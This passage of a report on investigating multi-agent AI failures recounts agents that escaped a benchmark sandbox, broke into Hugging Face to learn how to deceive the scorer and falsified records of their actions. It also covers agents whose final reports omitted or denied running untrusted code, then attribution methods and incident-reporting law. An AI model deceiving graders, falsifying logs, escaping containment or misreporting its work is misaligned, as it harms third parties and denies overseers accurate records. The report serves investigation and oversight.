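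Before restarting, a team should test whether agents can get out by any route, as well as whether the known fault is gone. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July after closing the route it had found, and agents reached the internet by another route just after midnight. In preliminary experiments since then, running the tests with the software and instructions from OpenAI's own products reduced the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A few agents might still misbehave in a test with tens of thousands, and one agent was enough to start the main message board.

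### How the outside investigation worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of free credits to run its models. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice, so they spent six days on its premises between late July and mid-August.

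On the first two visits, the investigators worked mainly with about 285 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To check for gaps, the investigators picked messages from the board at random and looked for transcripts from the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were not in the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

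For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym agent that had used the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time the investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a particular agent. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.

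On their third visit, the larger set of transcripts also let the investigators discover that agents had successfully falsified some records of their own actions. An earlier search for deception had missed this. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries. All the cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out more sophisticated falsification that their search had missed.

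OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs or different runs, but neither report reconciles them. Either way, an investigator should compare an agent's transcript with records the agent could not change, such as the warehouse's count of parcels in the marketplace.

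Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another did not make clear that an agent in the transcripts had deliberately written an innocent-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand but expect that errors remain.

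GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A second review by a model from another developer would have been a useful check. Investigators should arrange access to suitable models in advance, because safety filters can get in the way of this work. The filters on GPT-5.6 Sol caused problems until OpenAI gave the investigators a version without the cyber filters. Hugging Face used models that anyone can download, including GLM-5.2, to decode the attackers' files.

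### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's report instead describes the attack largely as an attempt to steal the answers to their tests.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by forbidden means. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a search for information about this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

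The investigators used software to classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking answers or other agents' transcripts. When the software had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and answers or transcripts for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. They also warn that the two motives were hard to separate, since an agent might seek another's transcript to learn how the scorer had judged it.

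Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and one that persuaded another agent not to email a dataset's owner from a compromised machine. Most continued anyway, often because their task seemed impossible and others were already involved. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to a person, and none reported it.

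Given these findings, removing test answers from the internet would leave the main motive in place. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents a permitted way to say that a task cannot be done, would address it more directly. A reporting channel might also help, because some agents wrote that they had nobody to tell. But others thought reporting was not their job, so people running a test should not count on agents to warn them.

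### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI's terms limited the investigation. The company chose the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. It could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms. It let them quote only 30 of the more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning in their private version, so they had to paraphrase others.

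Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, give 26 June as the agreed starting date, but almost every transcript they read came from 7 July or later. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and its response. The investigators therefore could not assess the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

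These terms could reasonably raise doubts about the investigation's independence. Wijk and colleagues say that they stand by their conclusions and that they noted any removal by OpenAI that they considered important. OpenAI's staff answered their questions and supplied more data than first planned, including evidence that the company's original selection had been incomplete. But the investigators also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and say that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

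The report is therefore much stronger evidence about the agents than about OpenAI. The random tracing of messages gives good reason to think the investigators saw most of what happened on the main board. But the tracing compared two sets of data that OpenAI had supplied, because the investigators could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the store. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in a way that mattered, but they cannot rule it out. A comparison with Hugging Face's own logs would be a stronger test, because OpenAI does not control them.

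METR had described a broader investigation in a post in late July. After an incident, outsiders would establish which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. The agreement with OpenAI covered all of this. METR also wanted investigators to ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. The agreement left out these questions, although a developer needs to answer them to fix the root cause.

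OpenAI reported that training had sometimes rewarded the internal model for exploring systems outside its task, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. No outside investigator has confirmed this. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, which was sensible containment. But investigators would need to run the model to test what it would do in other circumstances, and OpenAI could still let them run a copy on machines with no connection to any other system.

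Companies can agree on such terms before an incident, when they do not yet know whom an investigation might embarrass. The marketplace could require every firm to keep its agents' logs for a fixed period and to give an outside investigator access to them after a serious loss. The investigator would choose which records to examine and could follow the evidence to earlier dates. A firm could remove trade secrets and personal data from the published report, but the investigator could say where it had done so. The same terms should cover the marketplace's own conduct.

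## Tracing a failure to an agent, a person or an interaction

An investigator who has all the firms' logs still has to work out which acts produced the loss. This task, called causal attribution, is separate from deciding who had a duty to prevent the loss or who must pay for it. Investigators can read the trace backwards from the harm, replay the episode with one act changed, or divide the loss among everyone who contributed. In the marketplace, replaying the episode and dividing the loss both point mainly to the retailer, which may be the firm that least deserves the blame.

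### Reading the trace backwards

The investigator starts with the harm and asks what each agent was responding to. In the marketplace, the investigator traces the second parcel back to the supplier's agent, then to the broker's agent and finally to the retailer's agent, which had received no confirmation. Comparing what each agent received with what it passed on shows that the broker's agent received the order number but didn't pass it on.

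An agent can pass on an error that it did not introduce. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) describe a program that correctly worked out that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ended up in the final answer. Their software checks selected hand-offs and labels whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. Adding these labels to a map of which steps depended on which raised the map's accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in four sets of failures.

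Backward tracing requires complete messages, identifiers that link one firm's log to the next, and records that the agents could not change, since agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of theirs. Omissions are harder to find because a check that never happened leaves no entry in the supplier's log, so the investigator has to compare the log with what the supplier's agent should have done. The investigator should also trace the failure past the agents to people, such as the employee who set the retailer's timeout or the manager who approved the broker's software.

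A long trace usually contains several errors, and reading it does not show which ones caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports on one set of 143 traces, in which 81 per cent had more than one marked error and the average was about four. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that happened alongside it. They want causal claims to be based on replays or on a method validated by replays.

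### Replaying the episode with one act changed

In a replay, investigators restore the system to its state just before an action, change that action and let the agents continue. They also run a control with the original action, because the agents might do better on a second attempt anyway.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this method to test how well 13 models could diagnose failures in a simulated back office of an online retailer. Each model read 62 failed runs and proposed replacing one action in each. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own action. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51 percentage points compared with the original actions. The model therefore found a way to repair many runs, but the action it replaced was not always the original cause of the failure, because a good action late in a run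 can make up for an earlier mistake.

To replay a run exactly, investigators need the same task, code and settings, and software that always does the same thing when given the same inputs, according to *Repair or Resample?* (2026). They also need a record of every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run, and must check that each recorded response matches the request it answers. They can then reuse the recorded responses to rebuild the run up to the changed act, even if the model's outputs are random. After the change, the agents face a new situation that the recordings don't cover.

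From that point on, replays can differ because language models' output is usually partly random and tools can fail at random. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed how random tool failures can mislead investigators even without a language model. They saved 24 states of a simulated system, restored each one and let a fixed program continue. The restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

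The restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved states omitted the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed, and restoring that position removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final result in this test, so they may matter less to an investigator who only wants to know how many parcels shipped.

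Investigators often cannot control randomness this closely when a developer hosts the model. They can instead run many replays with the original act and many with the act changed, then compare how often the failure occurs. For example, if the goods ship twice in 45 of 50 replays with the original act and in 5 of 50 with the changed one, the change reduces the rate of double shipments by 80 percentage points.

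Repetition does not help when a counterparty cannot take part. The broker may have replaced its agent, and an employee who now knows about the loss will not react as before. Investigators can reuse the broker's old messages only if the changed act would not have affected them. Otherwise they need a stand-in for the broker's agent, and the result depends on how closely the stand-in imitates it. The marketplace could reduce this problem by requiring firms to keep old versions of their agents for a fixed period.

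### The but-for test and its blind spot

The but-for test asks whether the loss would have happened without a particular act. The facts of the marketplace example give these answers:

| What the investigators change | Shipments | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | $300,000 |
| The retailer's agent does not resend the order | 1 | None |
| The broker's agent keeps the order number | 2 | $300,000 |
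| The supplier's agent checks order numbers | 2 | $300,000 |
| The broker's agent keeps the number and the supplier's agent checks it | 1 | None |

The test singles out the retailer's resend and clears both the broker and the supplier, because either of their faults was enough once the order had been resent. Each firm can therefore point to the other's fault to show that its own made no difference, although correcting both faults would have prevented the loss. Investigators should also change acts in combination, as testers do before deployment. (Courts use a but-for test too, with exceptions for some cases of this kind.)

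Researchers building software to find the cause of a failure face the same difficulty. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, if the later actions were also adjusted to be correct. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also looks for the earliest correction that would turn failure into success, but assumes that the agents would otherwise behave as before.

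Suppose resending the order was not a mistake. The decisive error is then the broker's under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because a supplier's agent that acted correctly would have used the number. There is no decisive error under the definition in *Who Broke the System?*, because the supplier's agent would still have ignored the number.

Failures without a decisive step may be common. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failures by simulated customer-service agents and found a step that made the task impossible to complete in only 66 of them (11 per cent). In the others, the agent typically stopped while it could still have completed the task. The proportion of failures with a decisive step ranged from 0 to 87 per cent, depending on the agent and the type of work.

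### Dividing the loss with the Shapley value

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a result among several contributors. In the marketplace, imagine that all three firms start without the act in question. The retailer's agent does not resend, the broker's agent keeps order numbers and the supplier's agent checks them. The three real acts then join one at a time, and each is charged with any loss that appears when it joins. An act's Shapley value is its average charge over every possible order of joining:

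φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]

Here *n* is the number of acts, *P* is the set of acts that joined before act *i*, and *v* is the loss that a set of acts produces. The sum covers all *n*! orders, which is six for three acts. The loss appears once the resend and at least one of the other two faults are present.

| Order of joining | Act charged with the $300,000 |
|---|---|
| Retailer, broker, supplier | Broker's dropped number |
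| Retailer, supplier, broker | Supplier's missing check |
| Broker, retailer, supplier | Retailer's resend |
| Broker, supplier, retailer | Retailer's resend |
| Supplier, retailer, broker | Retailer's resend |
| Supplier, broker, retailer | Retailer's resend |

The loss is charged to the resend in four of the six orderings and to each of the other two acts in one. The retailer's share is therefore two thirds of the $300,000 loss, or $200,000, and the broker and the supplier each have a one-sixth share, or $50,000. This method assigns part of the loss to the broker and the supplier, even though the but-for test clears them.

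To use the method, investigators need to know what would have happened under every combination of acts. Three acts have eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million, and each combination may need many replays. Investigators therefore usually have to estimate the shares from a sample. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) provides open-source software that estimates Shapley values for steps that interact, though its published validation uses artificial cases with known answers.

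### Why these shares do not measure blame

The retailer's large share does not show whether its agent acted badly. Resending the order may well have been reasonable, because the agent could not tell whether the first one had arrived, and without a second attempt the retailer might have received nothing. The agent also included the order number, which would have let a careful supplier recognise the repeat. The other two faults are harder to excuse, because ordinary software can copy a number from one message to the next and compare it with past orders.

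The loss could not have happened without the resend, but it needed only one of the other two faults, the broker's or the supplier's. The retailer's share is therefore four times the broker's, and the broker's share is smaller than it would be if the supplier had not also been careless.

The shares also depend on which acts the investigator includes. If the investigator treats resending after a timeout as normal background activity, only two acts remain, and the broker and the supplier bear $150,000 each. If the investigator instead adds the marketplace's failure to hold repeat orders as a fourth act, the retailer and the marketplace bear $125,000 each, and the broker and the supplier $25,000 each. The broker's share ranges from $25,000 to $150,000, although its conduct doesn't change.

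Blame depends on what each firm knew, what it had agreed to do and how easily it could have prevented the loss. If an employee approved the resend, that approval would count as a cause under the but-for test, and the employee's blame would depend on the same factors.

### How well software finds the agent and the step

Developers would like to automate the tracing of failures because people find it slow and difficult. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. Software assembled all of these systems except one, which was carefully built by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their initial judgements and settled them by discussion, so the dataset's answers involve some opinion.

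Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having a language model find the same agent and step. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for finding the step 14.2 per cent. These figures are averages across both kinds of system, and across tests in which the model did and did not have the correct answer to the original task. The table shows the harder case, in which the model does not have that answer, alongside two methods from 2026, one by Guo and colleagues and the other by Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*.

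| Method | Agent, software-assembled systems | Step, software-assembled systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best result of Zhang and colleagues with GPT-4o | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |

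Bakish and colleagues automate backward tracing. One agent maps which steps in the log influenced which others, and another follows those links back from the failure, checking the original log before blaming an earlier step. This method and that of Guo and colleagues differ by only one correct answer in identifying the responsible step in each part of the dataset, so neither is clearly better at it.

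Better models seem to explain most of the progress since 2025. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4 per cent of the software-assembled cases just by reading the whole log, compared with 13.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Bakish and colleagues also report that their method came within three steps of the marked one 84 per cent of the time, but that is a loose test because these logs have at most ten steps.

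Results on other datasets can look much better. Guo and colleagues reached 80.9 per cent on a set of failures that researchers created by planting errors, but a model that simply read the whole log scored 78.7 per cent on the same set. Failures with only one agent are also easier to trace. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes them from its tests on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, because existing methods already get nearly all of them right.

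A method may score highly without reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on some sets, because the agents there usually failed by giving up at the end. On the software-assembled part of Who&When, the best such rule, always naming the first step, is right only about 16 per cent of the time, so the 2026 methods do use some information from the logs.

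Even so, the best methods name the wrong step in almost half of the easier cases and about 70 per cent of the harder ones. Bakish and colleagues warn against treating their results as definitive assignments of blame. The software is more useful for choosing which steps a person should check first, and it can also reveal patterns across many failures. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified which agent caused the most failures in the hand-built system, although they were often wrong about individual cases.

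### Asking the agents what happened

An investigator could also ask the agents to explain their part, but their reports can leave out the most important event. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a routine data task in a folder that also contained untrusted code. They ran 90 trials and used a monitor outside the agents' environment to record what happened to the files. The untrusted code ran in 62 trials, and in 49 of those the agent finished without mentioning the security problem.

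Three reports denied that the code had run, including one from a trial in which the independent logs recorded 19 executions. In ten trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the marker the code had left. These agents were not necessarily hiding anything, and some may not have understood what had happened. In 52 of the 62 trials, the agent had not explicitly recognised how the code could run by the time it first did. An investigator who relied on the final reports would still have missed most of the incidents.

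Agents' statements about responsibility may also be a poor guide to how they behave with others. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 400 pairs of agents play a game in which riskier choices could earn more but made a loss more likely. The result depended on both agents' choices. After each of 60 rounds, each agent said how much of the credit or blame was its own. The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

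Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though agents did so less. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests showed less of this bias. The link was weaker among agents and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's account of who was responsible therefore revealed little about how willing it was to compromise.

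Agents accepted more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, so their accounts were not arbitrary. Okada and colleagues tested only one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and assigned the agents different attitudes to risk, so other agents may behave differently. Despite these limits, the researchers caution against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight. An agent's explanation can still help investigators find a log entry they had not thought to read.

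## Reporting incidents to authorities, affected parties and the public

Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, but a company whose passwords have leaked needs a warning within hours. The first report therefore usually goes out before anyone knows the cause. As of December 2026, laws in California and the European Union require some AI companies to report their most serious incidents to an authority, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027. These laws don't cover most failures among agents, so disclosure depends on contracts, other laws or goodwill.

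### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as National Law Review reports. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold. Both laws list the same four "critical safety incidents" that a developer must report:

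- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

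A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having systemic risk. Both sets of rules use the term "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act calls a company that develops a system and puts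 it on the market the system's provider.

| Rule | Who must report | What counts | To whom | How soon | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | 1 January 2027 |
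| Both states, if death or serious injury is imminent | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | At most 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
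| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and changed the dates for high-risk systems. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The text that the Council of the European Union (2026) published does not postpone Article 73, but it postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty has little to apply to until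 those rules take effect. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Developers of the largest models must report incidents "without undue delay", which sets no fixed deadline. A voluntary EU code of practice suggests limits ranging from 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property. The suggested limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is 5 days.

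A company can report an incident before it finishes its investigation. Both states let developers amend a report later, and the EU accepts an incomplete first report from providers of high-risk systems. Those providers must also tell the authorities before they change a system in a way that could affect later findings about the incident's cause.

These duties add to those under other laws. For example, if an agent leaks customers' personal data in the EU, the company responsible for the data normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, no matter which model the agent runs on.

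### Multi-agent failures that fall outside the rules

The marketplace's loss of $300,000 is far below the $1 billion threshold in California and New York. Reaching it would take more than 3,300 such losses, all from a single incident. Neither law defines "single incident", so it is unclear whether thousands of agents on one model making the same mistake in different marketplaces would count as one incident or thousands. Even a loss above $1 billion might not qualify, because a duplicate order involves no weapon, crime or escape from control.

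The retailer, the broker and the supplier have no duty to report under either state's law because none of them trained a frontier model. If one of their agents runs on such a model, the model's developer must report only the critical safety incidents it discovers, and nobody has to tell the developer about the loss. The EU will require deployers to inform providers, but only for high-risk systems, and ordinary purchasing is not listed as a high-risk use.

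Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for California's reporting portal. A retailer could use this route, but the state must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's.

Even a serious failure could go unreported if each party sees only a fragment of it. Suppose agents from four companies together disable a payment network. One company sees its agent request a password, the second sees a password issued, and the others see ordinary commands. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and perhaps none of the four ever would. Both states also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not "materially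 contribute" to the harm. Each developer could argue that its model's part was too small, just as the broker and the supplier can each blame the other.

Reports of the same incident may go to different authorities. Under the Omnibus, a provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model usually reports to the AI Office, while one that uses another company's model reports to a national authority. The AI Office must pass information to the authority in the provider's home country, but someone still has to recognise that two reports describe the same event.

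### Delay in the Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. That was at least 72 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after the discovery, depending on its exact date. A hearing followed in October.

A 72-hour limit would have required notice by 3 September at the latest. OpenAI may or may not have met a 15-day limit. But an intrusion like this one would normally fall outside both states' definitions of a critical safety incident. Even if it had qualified, OpenAI's report would have gone to an office in California, which may forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies. The law does not mention foreign governments or affected organisations.

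Legal deadlines would also not have shortened the gap between June and August, because they start only when a company discovers the incident or learns enough to suspect it. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet a strict deadline and still give warning months after the incident. Only better monitoring and record-keeping can shorten that initial delay.

The second delay is easier to shorten. A developer that finds a government portal's address in its agents' logs can immediately send the portal's staff the dates, accounts and network addresses involved. They can then search their own records while the developer keeps investigating. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations within a day by comparing details like these.

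### Voluntary reports and public databases

Firms can also report incidents that no law covers, but these reports are hard to compare if they describe failures differently. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including what happened, how severe the harm was and which system was involved. The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system leads to harm, from a hazard, such as a near miss, which could plausibly lead to an incident.

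The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm from all kinds of AI and groups reports about the same event. The OECD's monitor sorts news stories about incidents and hazards, and a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology relabels the AI Incident Database's records. Because these collections overlap, adding their totals would count some events more than once.

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry because the general databases do not consistently record what an agent did, which tools it used and how much autonomy it had. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left the 487 records used earlier to check test plans. These records cover events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026, and each has a link to a source and a quotation from it. The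 team set aside another 52 leads that they could not support with a source and quotation.

A quotation shows that a source made a claim, but the claim may be wrong. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would agree independently. The search was in English and probably missed events reported only in other languages.

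The registry separates realised harm to people or organisations from weaknesses that someone has only demonstrated. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. The registry counts this as demonstrated because no one documented harm to a customer. But a demonstration can also do harm. In one from 2026, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

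| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that someone found and disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Harm occurred in 38 per cent of the records, but this figure is almost useless for estimating how often agents do harm. If researchers had published twice as many weaknesses and demonstrations, with the same small share causing harm, the figure would have dropped to about 24 per cent without any agent becoming safer. Calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of times agents ran, including those when nothing went wrong, because ten failures in 1,000 runs would be alarming but ten in 10 million might not be. The registry does not have this total.

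Comparisons within the registry can mislead in the same way. Among the 336 records in which an agent running on generative AI took the action, harm occurred in 54 per cent of the records for fully autonomous agents and 8 per cent of those for assistants. However, 33 of the 59 records for autonomous agents came from attacks in real use or failures without an attacker, compared with 7 of the 83 for assistants. The difference in harm could come from how people discover and publish these events, so it cannot show that autonomy caused the harm.

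The registry is better for finding individual cases. A broker could search it for cases in which an agent lost information at a hand-off, then test its own agent for the same fault, but the descriptions would often be incomplete. In 390 of the 487 cases, the sources do not show whether safeguards worked. They also contain too little information about what authority the agents had, whether anyone could reverse the action, and how much money was lost. Better reports would have to come from the firms involved, because outsiders rarely know these details.

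### Near misses and aviation's example

Suppose a warehouse worker had noticed the second parcel and stopped it. The retailer would have lost nothing, and the firms would have had little reason to tell anyone. But the broker's agent would still drop order numbers and the supplier's agent would still ignore them, so the next repeat order could cause the full $300,000 loss. Other firms could learn the same lesson from a report of the near miss, without that loss.

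California and New York define four kinds of critical safety incident, and only one, a model deceiving its developer, can qualify without actual harm. Reporting near misses is therefore almost entirely voluntary.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in United States aviation have been able to send confidential incident reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go straight to the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that can punish the people who file them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

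The system works partly because reporting helps pilots protect their licences. A company that deploys agents has no such licence, so a similar offer from a government would be worth less to it. Pilots also usually know when they have had a close call, whereas a near miss between agents may be recorded only in logs that nobody reads. An AI version would therefore need to offer a reward that matters to firms and accept reports from both employees and software that monitors agents.

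Some of this could start inside the marketplace. The operator, which can already suspend a firm's account, could promise not to do so over a near miss that the firm reports within two days. A neutral organisation would be better placed to receive these reports than the operator, whose own mistakes may have contributed to the near miss. The reports would still not show how common near misses are. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that its own reports cannot show the total number of incidents or a reliable trend.

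### A report that several firms can use

A report on a multi-agent failure has to describe the connections between agents as well as each agent's actions. The example below is a first report by the marketplace's operator, who can see more of the order's path than any of the three firms can.

| Field | Entry for the duplicate order |
|---|---|
| Event and harm | The supplier shipped the retailer's order twice, with a loss of $300,000. This is realised harm, with no sign of an attacker so far. |
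| Agents and models | The retailer's, the broker's and the supplier's purchasing or sales agents. Each firm is to supply the model, software version and instructions in use at the time. |
| Links | Orders go from retailer to broker to supplier, and confirmations come back the same way. |
| Authority | The retailer wanted one delivery. Its agent could place orders, the broker's could forward them, and the supplier's could have goods shipped. The retailer is checking whether its agent's authority covered a repeat order. |
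| Trace | The retailer's agent got no reply before its timeout and resent the order with its number. The broker's agent forwarded the repeat without the number. The supplier's agent, which does not check order numbers, had the goods shipped again. |
| Safeguards and reversibility | Nothing stopped the repeat before shipment. Recovering the goods now takes both sides' cooperation. |
| Other parties notified | The three firms, and every other buyer and supplier that uses the broker, with a request to check for duplicates. |
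| Unknowns | Why the confirmation was late; whether the broker's agent dropped other order numbers; whether other suppliers' agents ignore them; which models the agents share. |

The trace records what happened without identifying a main cause. At this stage, calling the event "the retailer's duplicate order" could lead other firms to fix their timeouts without adding the checks they lack. The list of unknowns shows which parts may change, and the operator should send a new version to everyone who received the first.

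If each firm reported separately, an authority might never connect the three reports, especially since the broker's record of the repeat lacks the order number that would link it to the others. The operator should issue one incident number for all the firms to use. The firms can match their records by time, buyer and item, and attach the original messages.

### How much to disclose, and to whom

Publishing every detail at once can help attackers. Even with the duplicate order, a dishonest supplier that learned about the retailer's timeout could delay confirmations to get extra sales. The operator should first tell the firms that can fix the faults, then publish the details once it has begun to enforce a check on order numbers. It should set the publication date in advance so that a firm that is slow to fix its agent cannot keep everyone else uninformed. The operator should immediately warn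 firms that may have received duplicates to check their orders, but the warning does not have to mention the timeout.

Companies are more willing to send authorities full details if these stay confidential. California and New York both exempt reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests and will publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. But there are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful to other firms could reveal which company it describes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (January 2026) counted only two that were publicly known, OpenAI and xAI.

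A report can also become evidence against the company that wrote it. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act does not let people sue under the act, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. A large developer, defined as a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can face a penalty for failing to report of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

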